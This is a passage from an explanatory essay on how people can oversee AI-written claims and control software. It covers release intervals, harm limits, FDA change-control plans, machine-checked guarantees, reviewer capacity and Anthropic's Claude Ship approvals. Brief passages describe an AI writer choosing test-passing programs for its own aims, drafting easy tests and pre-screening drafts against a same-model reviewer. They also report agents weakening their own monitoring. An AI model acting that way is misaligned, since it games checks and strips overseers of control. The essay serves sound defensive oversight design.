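Another reason to wait between releases is that a release can change the environment it runs in. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every data point, with "lazy" deployment, which collects more data between releases. Greedy deployment works well if each release has little effect on the data. If the effect is strong, lazy deployment settles faster, and it also spares users from constantly adapting to new models. For example, doctors may need weeks to adjust to a new insurance rule, so a writer that revises the rule after a few days is responding to doctors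 who are still adjusting to the previous version. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses both schedules in an environment that changes over time.

### What a longer interval buys

A longer interval between releases gives people more time to read the code, see what it does in use and reverse it before anything else depends on it. This matters most when harm appears late. If a bad rule takes 60 days to visibly affect patients' health and the insurer releases every 15 days, about four later releases will build on it before anyone sees the harm. Staff will also struggle to work out which release caused it.

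Researchers who study how often to save computer work disagree about how much such delays should matter. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when errors take very long to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that the square-root formula holds whatever the delay, but its derivation assumes that the time between errors is much longer than the time needed to detect them. Saxena and colleagues' more cautious conclusion suits software releases better, because the effects of successive releases overlap.

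But a longer interval doesn't limit what the program does between releases. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, a release that runs for 47 days makes 47,000 decisions. Reviewers can foresee those decisions if the program is a short rule about diabetes and body mass index, but not if it uses a language model to decide how to handle each patient and then sends the emails itself. Such a program could do more in an afternoon than the short rule could in a year, and a longer interval would only let it run longer without inspection.

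### Limiting interval and breadth together

Robotics engineers face a similar problem when they let an untrusted controller drive a robot and keep a simple, trusted one in reserve. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming such robots, uses the set of states from which the robot can reach only safe states within a time Δ. The trusted controller takes over if the robot could otherwise leave the safe region in less than 2Δ. The guarantee holds only if the untrusted controller's outputs stay within an assumed set of actions, so it depends on the breadth of that set as well as on time. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a robot can be safe at the moment of handover and still be bound to crash because of inertia and delays, so the handover must come while recovery is still possible.

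A similar rule for software is that *whatever a release could do before people have inspected and reversed it must be something they can put right*. Let h be the most harm its permitted outputs could cause in a day, d the number of days needed to reverse it, and H the most harm the operator can repair at tolerable cost. Then

h × (τ + d) ≤ H

The program's breadth affects the time between releases through h. The operator has to calculate h from what the program is *able* to output, because its good behaviour so far doesn't limit what it could do next.

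Suppose the insurer's staff can reopen and correct 100 wrongly denied claims, and reversing a release takes five days. If the program can deny at most four claims a day without involving a person, it would take 25 days to deny 100, so it may run for 20 days. If the cap is two a day, it may run for 45. If it can deny 50 a day, it could reach 100 in two days, before the staff had finished reversing the release. No interval between releases is short enough for that program, so the insurer has to narrow the program.

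The rule sets a maximum interval, while testing and observation set a minimum. If the minimum is longer than the maximum, the program is too broad, and releasing it more often will not help. Otherwise the operator can use the cost formula to choose an interval between the two.

The total change across a series of releases needs a limit as well. If each release may change 2% of decisions outside its declared purpose and the insurer will accept 10% in total, people should compare the running program with a fully reviewed reference version after at most five releases. That means at least every five months with monthly releases, or every five weeks with weekly ones. To release more often without making this comparison more often, the insurer has to allow less change in each release.

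Whether a program falls within these limits can depend on how the operator measures breadth. A program that only buys and sells one company's shares has a single task and may be easy to read, but it could lose a lot of money within minutes. An operator who counted kinds of action would approve it, while one who measured possible harm would reject it until somebody capped how much it could trade.

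If a neural network labels files as malicious or harmless and a person decides what to do about each label, h is small, and the rule permits a long interval even though nobody can read the network. The rule limits damage here, but people must still inspect what runs. If an engineer later connects the labels to a tool that deletes files, h rises sharply without any change to the network, so the operator has to recalculate h whenever the program's connections change.

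Some harm can't be repaired. If one wrong denial could kill a patient, H is zero for that kind of denial and no interval satisfies the rule, so the program must not be able to issue such a denial by itself. The rule will also forbid some releases that would have done no harm, just as the robots' trusted controller sometimes takes over when it doesn't need to.

The hardest case is the earlier series in which the insurer's software ended up making the most expensive patients wait. The March release added the treatment codes but changed no decisions on claims, so it had zero leakage and did almost no harm. The June release only moved simple claims to a faster queue. Both would pass. The September release would fail only if the insurer had counted waiting as harm and set a limit on it. Even then, the insurer would learn only that patients were waiting too long. Somebody would have to read the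 three releases side by side to discover that they worked together.

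## Deciding what a person signs off

An insurer that releases a new rule every two weeks can ask its medical director to approve each one, or it can ask her to approve something that lasts longer. She could approve a specification and a set of tests, and let any program that passes them go live. She could set a permitted range, so that the writer has to ask again only when it wants to go beyond it. Or she could approve a statement that every release must satisfy, and leave a machine to check the proof. All of these count as *sign-off*, which means a decision by a person, who could refuse, that a release or a class of releases may run. They preserve different amounts of the safety property:

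| What the person approves | Who inspects a release before it runs? | Does it stay fixed until the next inspection? | Can a person refuse it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | A person | Yes | Yes |
| Specification and tests | A machine, on the cases tested | Yes, but no person inspects its replacement | No |
| Permitted range | A machine, which checks that it is in the range | Yes, but a person inspects its replacement only if it leaves the range | Only if it leaves the range |
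| Machine-checked guarantee | A machine, for the guaranteed property only | Yes, but no person inspects its replacement | No |

None of these choices confines the writer, so the operator has to do that separately.

### Every change

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework in which an expert approves every correction to an AI agent that processes invoices. The expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a second AI agent helps her turn the description into a rule. Software then checks the rule's format and tests how it would affect other invoices. The expert accepts or refuses the rule only after these checks. Changes to the agent's own logic, or to the rulebook for the whole system, need approval from several people.

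Even so, much of what acts in this system has never been inspected. The rules correct the output of an agent that the framework treats as a black box. Fixed conditions determine when a rule applies, but only the simplest rules then fill in a known value. The others call a language model to work out the correction. The expert has therefore approved when the model is called and what it is asked to do, but not its answer. Approving every change preserves the safety property only if a person can also read the thing being changed.

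With readable code, this is the strictest and slowest of the four arrangements. It still wouldn't have stopped the series of releases that made the most expensive patients wait. The insurer could make catching such a series more likely by attaching the last several releases to every request and noting which earlier change each new one depends on. The September release needed the treatment codes from March, and a reviewer who saw this would at least have had a reason to ask what the codes were for.

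### The specification and the tests

If a person approves only the specification and the tests, the writer can choose any program that passes, and there may be many. Suppose the insurer's rule depends on nine yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the patient has type 2 diabetes or a body mass index of at least 30. Those facts can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. If the tests cover 500 of the combinations, the program can approve or deny each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules pass every test. A writer with an aim of its own could choose the rule that best served that aim.

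*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and that code which works may still be insecure or badly made. But this program is small enough for the insurer to test all 512 combinations. The tests then settle every decision, so automatic release is about as safe as the answers that people wrote down. The writer may still choose how to arrange the code, but not who gets the drug. Lehman called this kind of program S-type, meaning that its specification is a complete statement of the problem.

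Most useful programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so an operator may have a language model judge the cases that the tests miss. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, use a block-stacking experiment to show how badly this can go. GPT-4 judged 100 plans for moving blocks into a required arrangement. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. An ordinary program could distinguish the valid plans from the invalid ones by checking each against the rules of the task. Newer models would do better than GPT-4, but the operator still has to measure how often the judge accepts bad work, which requires an independent reference.

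The approval can also go out of date. The medical director's tests record what she thought in January about the patients she had in mind then. If circumstances change, the AI will keep producing programs that pass, and nothing in the pipeline will show that the tests need replacing. An operator who releases new versions automatically therefore needs to set a date on which the specification and the tests expire unless somebody renews them.

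### A range of changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulators have the most detailed version of a permitted range. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas developers expect AI-enabled devices to change. Under the usual rules, a maker has to apply again for each significant change. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

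The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for the same three parts as the 2024 version, which explains them at length.

1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often updates will come, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device gets the same update. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
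2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance. Developers may not use the test data while they build the update, and the maker compares the new version with both the original and the latest one. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and doesn't install the update.
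3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately. It also covers how one change affects another and what all of them do together.

The requirement to assess the changes together is especially relevant to AI-written software because it means someone must consider the whole series before the first release. Comparing each version with both the original and the latest version guards against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

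The guidance includes invented examples of what a plan doesn't cover. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it or a way to test it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes the change it had planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. That also needs a new application, because staying within the range means following the agreed method as well as making an agreed change.

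Changes to a device's intended use always fall outside a plan, and so do most changes to the conditions or patients the device is for. A maker who wants to alter the plan generally has to apply again. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that makers define limits on them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan under the 2025 guidance does not give a maker blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

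### How device makers have used the plans

Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers see this as a missed opportunity and don't know what is holding makers back. One possible reason is that a maker has to predict its changes precisely enough to write tests for them, which is hard when the causes of drift are unpredictable. Some makers may also have no changes planned.

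The public can't always see what a plan allows. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans had a public list of changes and 83% had a public protocol, but only 72% had a public impact assessment. The maker may still have done the work when a public summary is missing, since the FDA sees more than it publishes. But a hospital that wants to know the combined effect of all the permitted changes may have no way to find out.

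*Fibresolve*, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from chest scans, is a real example of an update under a plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the program's second version with the first on the same 300 patients, none of whose scans had been used to train either. The second version adds another neural network, which also takes account of a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the patients, the software uses the first version instead.

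The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients. The new one identified 37 of the 83 who had the disease, up from 34, and cleared 191 of the 217 who didn't, up from 188. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse on each measure.

A margin that wide would allow a real decline. The first measure was uncertain by about five points in either direction, so a version could have met the requirement even if the share of sick patients it found fell by five points. The plan limits how far such declines can add up by holding every version to the fixed targets set for the original device. An operator who copies the format should copy both the margin and the fixed targets.

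The update also shows that a permitted range can be defined for software nobody can read. Neither of the networks in Fibresolve is readable, and the approval rests entirely on tests. That may be reasonable for a tool that advises a doctor, but the plan for AI-written programs depends on people inspecting the code. An operator who wants to keep that inspection has to limit the range to readable code.

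### A range for the insurer

The FDA's rules don't apply to an insurer's claims software, but their format does transfer. Suppose the medical director allows the writer to add newly licensed drugs of the same type, and to move the body mass index limit between 27 and 32 when the national guideline moves. Everything else comes back to her:

| Proposed release | Within the range? |
|---|---|
| Adds a new drug of the same type | Yes |
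| Lowers the index limit from 30 to 28 to follow the guideline | Yes |
| Requires two failed treatments instead of one | No, it changes a condition outside the list |
| Asks doctors to record why each treatment failed | No, it collects new data |
| Sends simple claims to a faster queue | No, it adds a new kind of decision |

The last two rows are the March and June releases from the series that made expensive patients wait. Both would have passed a test of how many decisions they changed. They fail here because the range lists what a release *may* do, so the writer can't add something that looks harmless just because nobody thought to prohibit it. The medical director might still have approved them, but she would have been asked about data collection and queues before the September release could use either.

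How the operator describes the range matters more than how small it looks. Permission to change any one number in the rule would let the writer require two failed treatments, or ten, even though it sounds narrow. A better range also limits the effects, for instance by letting no more than 1% of archived claims change from approval to denial compared with the version the medical director last read.

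Approving a range also means approving every version inside it, in whatever order the writer releases them. With five settings of three values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible programs. The insurer can run all of them on archived claims before the medical director signs, and show her the worst ones. If there are too many versions to test, she can't know what she is approving, and the range should be smaller. Even with a well-tested range, the writer has some freedom to steer, since the writer chooses which of the 243 programs runs and for how long. The insurer can remove much of that freedom by tying each setting to an outside event, as the guideline does for the body mass index limit.

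### The European rule on planned changes

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

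Narrow software does not learn while it runs, so the exception fits it awkwardly. Its provider would probably have to rely on the general definition, which already excludes planned changes. Either way, the Act is much vaguer than the American guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the planned changes. The Act's idea of a substantial modification also doesn't match any concept in existing EU medical device law. The article treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model available.

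The two systems also differ in who approves the range. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU Act, many providers of high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, although outside bodies assess many medical devices. The person who approves the range may therefore work for the company that wants to use it.

It is too early to know how well the European rule works. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

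### A guarantee that a machine checks

A machine can also check each release against a mathematical requirement for every situation in a model of the environment, not just a sample of test cases. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, in which language models write controllers and a verifier accepts or rejects them.

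In the main test, a robot has to visit three goals in order on a grid while another object patrols part of it. Each of the robot's moves goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The controller is a list of readable rules. One of them allows any move that brings the robot closer to its next goal and can't make it slip into the patrolled area. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, and on the way to each it must avoid the moving object with probability at least 0.7.

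Before each run on a new map, the system works through these steps:

1. It builds a model of the map and asks a program called PRISM to check the current rule list. PRISM calculates the worst probability that the rules could lead to for each requirement.
2. If the current list fails, the system checks the others in its library and uses the one that passes most comfortably.
3. If none passes, a language model writes a new list. PRISM reports where and why it fails, and the model revises it, for up to seven rounds. Several such attempts run separately, and an automatic search then makes small repairs to the best results.
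4. If the new list passes on the new map, the system uses it and adds it to the library. Otherwise it postpones the run.

In one example, the worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third was 0.793 under the current list, just below the required 0.8. No stored list did better, so the model wrote a new one that achieved 0.822. No person saw either list, but people had approved the requirements, the model of the environment and the vocabulary used to write the rules.

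The rules carried over well to larger maps. Lists of rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 for grids of up to 11 by 11 passed on 91% of 42 new grids of up to 20 by 20, while the best controllers trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77%. On maps that shared a layout pattern, the figures were 89% and 60%. Two other language models got between 68% and 94% on these tests. On a problem about a Mars rover, every list passed every time. But in a version of Pac-Man, lists written for games of 14 to 18 steps all failed at 50 and 100 steps. The requirement there was very close to the best any controller could achieve.

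Reusing a list was also much faster than writing a new one. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and writing a new one took 808 seconds, about 300 times as long. Calculating a fresh strategy for a single map took 15 to 103 times as long as a check, so on maps of 14 by 14 a new list saved time overall after three uses. In sequences of randomly chosen maps, stored lists were enough for about 95% of the runs. This supports writing more general programs, since most changes in the surroundings needed no rewrite. When the stored Pac-Man lists were not enough, all 13 attempts to write a new one failed. A robot can wait in that situation, but a claims office can't stop deciding claims, so it would need people ready to take over.

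### Where the guarantee stops

Verifying a controller shows only that it meets its requirements. The robot has to avoid the moving object with probability at least 0.7 on each leg, so a controller can pass even if it collides with the object in up to 30% of runs on each leg. That is fine for a benchmark, but a person who sees only the word "verified" might expect a safer controller.

The guarantee also holds only for the model of the environment. Arya and colleagues assume that their models are exact, and they list checking against models updated from live data as future work. Real environments drift, and a small change can break the guarantee. Suppose a route includes ten risky moves, and the model gives each a 2% chance of a collision. The chance of no collision is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, which meets a requirement of at least 0.8. If the robot's wheels wear and the true chance of a collision rises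 to 3% per move, the result falls to 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, which misses the requirement even though the proof is still correct for the original model.

The operator can calculate how long such a guarantee should last. The route stops meeting the requirement when the chance of a collision rises from 2% to 2.2% per move. If wear adds 0.05 percentage points a month, that takes about four months. The operator can't rely on the robot's own record to detect this rise in time, because collisions are rare. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would take about 29,000 risky moves to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is safer to put the worst plausible figure into the model from the start. At 3%, the verifier would reject the ten-move route but accept one with seven risky moves, since 0.97⁷ = 0.81.

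Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024, was designed to divide the work in the same way on a larger scale. People and AI build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, people agree on a specification, and an AI has to prove that its solution meets the specification in that model. This proof, too, applies only to the model, so somebody still has to decide whether the model is good enough.

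Some useful guarantees don't need a model of the world. A machine can prove that the insurer's program never denies a patient whose record shows type 2 diabetes, or that recording another failed treatment never turns an approval into a denial. These statements are about the code alone, so drift can't make them false. But they don't establish that the record is right, or that doctors will keep filling it in the same way. The insurer can't guarantee total spending or patients' health, because nobody has a reliable model of how doctors will respond to the next rule. It could use proofs to rule out the few things that must never happen, allow routine changes within a set range, and require the medical director's approval for everything else.

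### What the writer must not control

All of these arrangements fail if the AI that rewrites the software can change what the person approved. The AI may not alter the specification, the tests or the permitted range, and any change of purpose must go back to a person for approval. If the approval depends on a model of the environment, the AI may not alter that model either.

Samani and Atkeson conclude that a system can restrict a language model's options only if something other than the model enforces the restriction, so instructing the AI that writes the software to respect its limits isn't enough. For a software pipeline, this means storing the specification and tests where the AI's account can read but not edit them, and having a separate program compare each release with the permitted range. Some tests should be hidden from the AI, because it can otherwise fit its program to the cases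 it has seen. Omran and colleagues also divide authority among people, so the experts who approve individual corrections can't change the core rules by themselves.

A writer can also influence the tests without editing them. If a busy reviewer asks the writer to draft next quarter's tests, it may produce easy ones, as the model in the MONA experiment learned to do. If the insurer draws its test cases from recent claims, earlier releases will have shaped those cases. If the writer reports a faulty test, someone else should judge the report and write any correction without using the writer's draft.

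The AI writer can also change without leaving any trace in the releases. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a change to the program being built from a change to the AI that builds it, such as new memories, tools or model weights. The deeper a change to the AI goes, the harder it is to trace or undo its effects. If the insurer switches to a newer model, a limit enforced by a separate program still holds, but anything inferred from the old writer's record no longer does, including the estimate of how often its releases contain faults that every check misses. If the medical director relied on that record when she set the range, she should review the range again.

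A change of purpose is the hardest thing on the list to detect. In the FDA's example, retraining meant only to reduce a hospital monitor's false alarms also gave it a new use, and the maker happened to notice. A practical test is whether anyone would use the software's output for a decision that the approved specification doesn't mention. Sometimes that happens without a new release. If the insurer's finance department starts using denied claims to choose which doctors to audit, doctors have a new reason to change what they record, and the rule now serves a purpose that nobody approved. The writer's code would look the same, so the medical director has to ask people how they use the results.

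## Checking that reviewers are able to refuse a release

To be able to refuse a release, a reviewer needs time to read it, enough understanding to see what is wrong with it, and the authority to keep the old version running while someone fixes the problem. An approval log doesn't show whether the reviewer had these. Suppose the medical director approved all 25 of last year's releases. They may all have been good, but she may also have had six minutes for each one, relied on a summary that the writer drafted, or known that a refusal would hold up other departments.

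People who are constantly asked for approval can end up approving nearly everything, including dangerous commands. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for the user's approval before it runs a command. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an essay from the software vendor Unless, relays figures that Anthropic reported, alongside a trial of 1,053 paid testers, when it made automatic checking the default. Users approved 97% of requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%.

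The 13.6% of dangerous commands caught is more worrying than the 97% approval rate, which isn't alarming by itself because most commands are probably harmless. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones, so people did better than chance but missed about six in seven. They were answering quick questions in the middle of other work, so a planned review of a short program should go better. A fair comparison with the automatic check would also have to count the harmless commands it blocked.

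### How much a reviewer can read

Careful review is possible only if

L / v ≤ H

where L is the number of changed lines per week, v is the number of lines a reviewer can read carefully in an hour, and H is the number of reviewer hours available per week. Suppose the insurer's claims software has 6,000 lines, of which 300 change each week, and a reviewer reads 150 lines an hour. (These figures are invented.) Review takes two hours a week, and a reviewer with four hours can manage it. If the writer starts changing 900 lines a week, review takes six hours. The reviewer must then read 225 lines an hour or leave a third of the changes unread, and the log will not show which she did.

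The speed v is the highest speed at which a reviewer still finds an acceptable share of the faults. It varies with the code and the person, so an operator has to measure it on the program in question by planting faults and timing the reviewers. The count of changed lines should include tests, settings and any instructions to a language model, as well as unchanged lines that the reviewer has to reread to understand the new ones.

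If releases arrive irregularly, reviewers need more hours than the reviews themselves take. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the length of one review, where ρ is the share of reviewer hours in use. The wait equals the length of one review at ρ = 0.5 and 19 times that at ρ = 0.95. If a review takes an hour and the reviewer has four hours a week, the longer wait is nearly five weeks. Managers will press her to hurry well before the work exceeds her hours, so an operator should plan to leave some of those hours free.

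AI can push a company far past this limit. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), written by three Anthropic engineers, reports that the number of changes entering the company's shared code each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending just five minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working time of more than 300 reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says customers had already told the company that many changes were getting "skims rather than deep reads". ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* adds that half of developers don't check AI-written code because it takes longer to review than a colleague's, but it doesn't name the survey, so that figure deserves little weight.

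An operator who can't meet the condition can hire more reviewers, release less, or ask people to approve something other than every change. Having reviewers read faster makes the calculated hours fit without making the review adequate.

### Which changes Anthropic lets through without a person

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe how the team reviews it. Claude runs the tests, and another AI agent examines the change without having seen the work that led to it. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate automatic review covers security. After that, a classifier (here, an AI system that reads the change and assigns it to a category) decides how many people must approve. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the engineers' report, gives the levels:

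| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for staff only, additions that a switch can turn off | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can call for another person when the risk level doesn't require one.

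The team aims to merge most changes into the main code with at most one person involved, who may be the author. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process can handle more work without a collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that people were unnecessary, because the models and the other checks could have improved over the same months. The number of mistakes may not have fallen. If merged changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many changes as before.

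A revert count also includes only harm that somebody noticed and traced to a change. The insurer would have had no reason to revert the release that added treatment codes, since it worked as described, and the release might have been rated low risk because it only added something. The Claude Code team tries to use as little human time as it can without causing more reverts or incidents, which is a reasonable aim for a programming tool. But an operator who doesn't trust the writer needs human inspection as part of the safety property, even when the revert rate is low.

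One change to an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of automatic review and repair in a single night. According to @IT, the engineers traced the history of the code that the AI reviewer kept flagging, and about 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer was finding a few more of the old problems in each round. A clean result from one AI review is therefore weak evidence that a release is free of faults.

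The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The share of internal changes that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds could also mean that the reviewer is missing faults, so the team tracks how many known bugs it catches. The team still lacks a mechanism that automatically requires more human approval when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes through without human approval, and an operator with fewer engineers has even more reason to wait for one.

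### Claude Ship

Anthropic now sells much of this arrangement to other companies. When it announced Code Review in March 2026, its Reddit account, ClaudeOfficial, wrote that the product would not approve changes: "That's still a human call." On November 23 of that year, the company launched Claude Ship, which can approve them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three parts. Code Review looks for faults, PR Steward repairs them, and Claude Approvals decides whether a change may go ahead under a policy that the customer writes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports from the documentation that if the customer also switches on automatic merging, a proposed change can be merged without a person touching it.

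Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's work. A customer misunderstood a page about which usage data a certain key could retrieve. A product manager asked an AI agent whether anyone was fixing the page, and the agent proposed a correction. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer agreed, Claude Approvals passed the change, and it merged the same evening. Few people would want a committee to review a fix like this. The risk depends on how far the policy extends beyond such cases, and Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security faults.

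The policy file is a permitted range, so anyone who can edit it, or edit the instructions that the AI agents follow, can change what needs a person's review. In *Claude Approvals*, the engineer Daine Mawer (2026) argues that the permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer a company's agents unguarded. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them in check. Mawer proposes that classifiers be able to add reviewers but never remove them. The second classifier in Anthropic's own process fits that rule, but the first doesn't, because its "low" rating removes the human reviewer. Under Mawer's rule, people would decide in advance which parts of the code need no reviewer.

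The settings can also make a change look approved when no person has approved it. GitHub, which hosts the code of Claude Ship's customers, can count a bot's approval towards the number a change needs, so Anthropic tells customers in a training course to require approval from named owners of the code. Anthropic also recommends that most customers start with a trial mode in which Claude approves nothing. But the developer ryanvale (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* that if the policy covers every file in a change, automatic code review usually stops for that change unless the policy asks for it. In trial mode the approval check normally ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass. A team could then see a passing mark on code that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed. Before relying on the settings, an operator should test them on a change that ought to fail.

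### AI reviewers compared with tired people

The best argument for AI review is that the reviews actually get done. The share of changes receiving substantial comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic started using its system. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews found something, with an average of 7.5 issues, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of all findings as wrong. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25. The programmer Simon Willison adds that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change. Tests, for example, can cover cases that a reader would not think of.

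Still, AI reviewers miss a great deal. *The 80% Threshold* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that automatic review would have caught about 33% of past bugs in live software. This suggests that AI review would have been a useful addition to the checks in place at the time, but that about two thirds of these bugs would still have got through. They were harder faults that the existing checks had already missed, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all faults that AI review would find.

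Adding more copies of the same reviewer may not help much. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If five reviewers made independent mistakes, they would all miss a fault only about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if half of those misses come from a blind spot that every copy has, 10% of faults get past all of them, however many copies vote.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's report is Claude. In his logs he found 51 cases in which a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice and a fault that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

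These results don't establish that the blind spots are specific to Claude. Some code changed between the two reviews, one large change produced 12 of the 29 serious cases, and paddo describes the numbers as a signal rather than a benchmark. More basically, there was no second review by Claude for comparison. It might also have found new bugs, as Claude kept doing during the night of 50 rounds. His repeated tests are better evidence, though there are few. On one task, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, no model from any company succeeded, so switching supplier doesn't remove every shared weakness.

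A shared blind spot is more dangerous if the writer has aims of its own. A writer built on the same model as the reviewer can review its drafts privately and submit only one that passes. A reviewer from another company makes this harder, as long as the writer can't consult it freely.

When narrow software is readable, the operator can have both AI and people review it. AI reviewers, including at least one from a different company, can look for faults in every release and block it until someone resolves them. A person then has fewer mistakes to find and can spend the time on what the release is for and what later releases could do with it. This helps only if the person still reads the program, and a busy person may stop doing so when the AI reviewers report no faults.

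### Signs that sign-off has failed

The refusal rate is the easiest sign to measure and to misread. If 4% of releases should be refused, a perfect reviewer has a 0.96²⁵ = 36% chance of having nothing to refuse in a year of 25 releases. A year without refusals therefore proves little unless an outside expert also rereads a random sample of the approved releases. If the expert would have refused several of them, the reviewer's approval is not working as a check.

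Time per changed line can expose a failure sooner. If the medical director approves a release with 600 changed lines after six minutes, she has covered 6,000 lines an hour, 40 times the careful speed in the earlier example, so she can't have read it carefully. A long review time doesn't show that she read carefully, because software can record how long a release was open, but she may have been at lunch for part of that time. An operator should look at the fastest approvals as well as the average, and at whether reviews get faster when the queue grows.

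The most direct test is to plant faults. Someone other than the writer and the reviewers adds a fault to a copy of a release and sends it through the normal approval process, while a separate block stops the copy from going live. Reviewers know this happens, but not when. The faults should resemble the ones the operator fears. For the insurer, those might include a reversed condition, a new field that nobody requested, and two releases that are harmful only in combination.

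The test needs more planted faults than most operators would expect. If reviewers find 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Even finding all 20 shows only that the true rate is probably above 86%. To show that it is at least 95%, with a 5% risk of error, reviewers would have to find 59 out of 59. At an insurer with 25 releases a year, that many planted faults would outnumber the real releases, so the insurer may have to run separate exercises on old releases. Those exercises should also include unaltered releases, since a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

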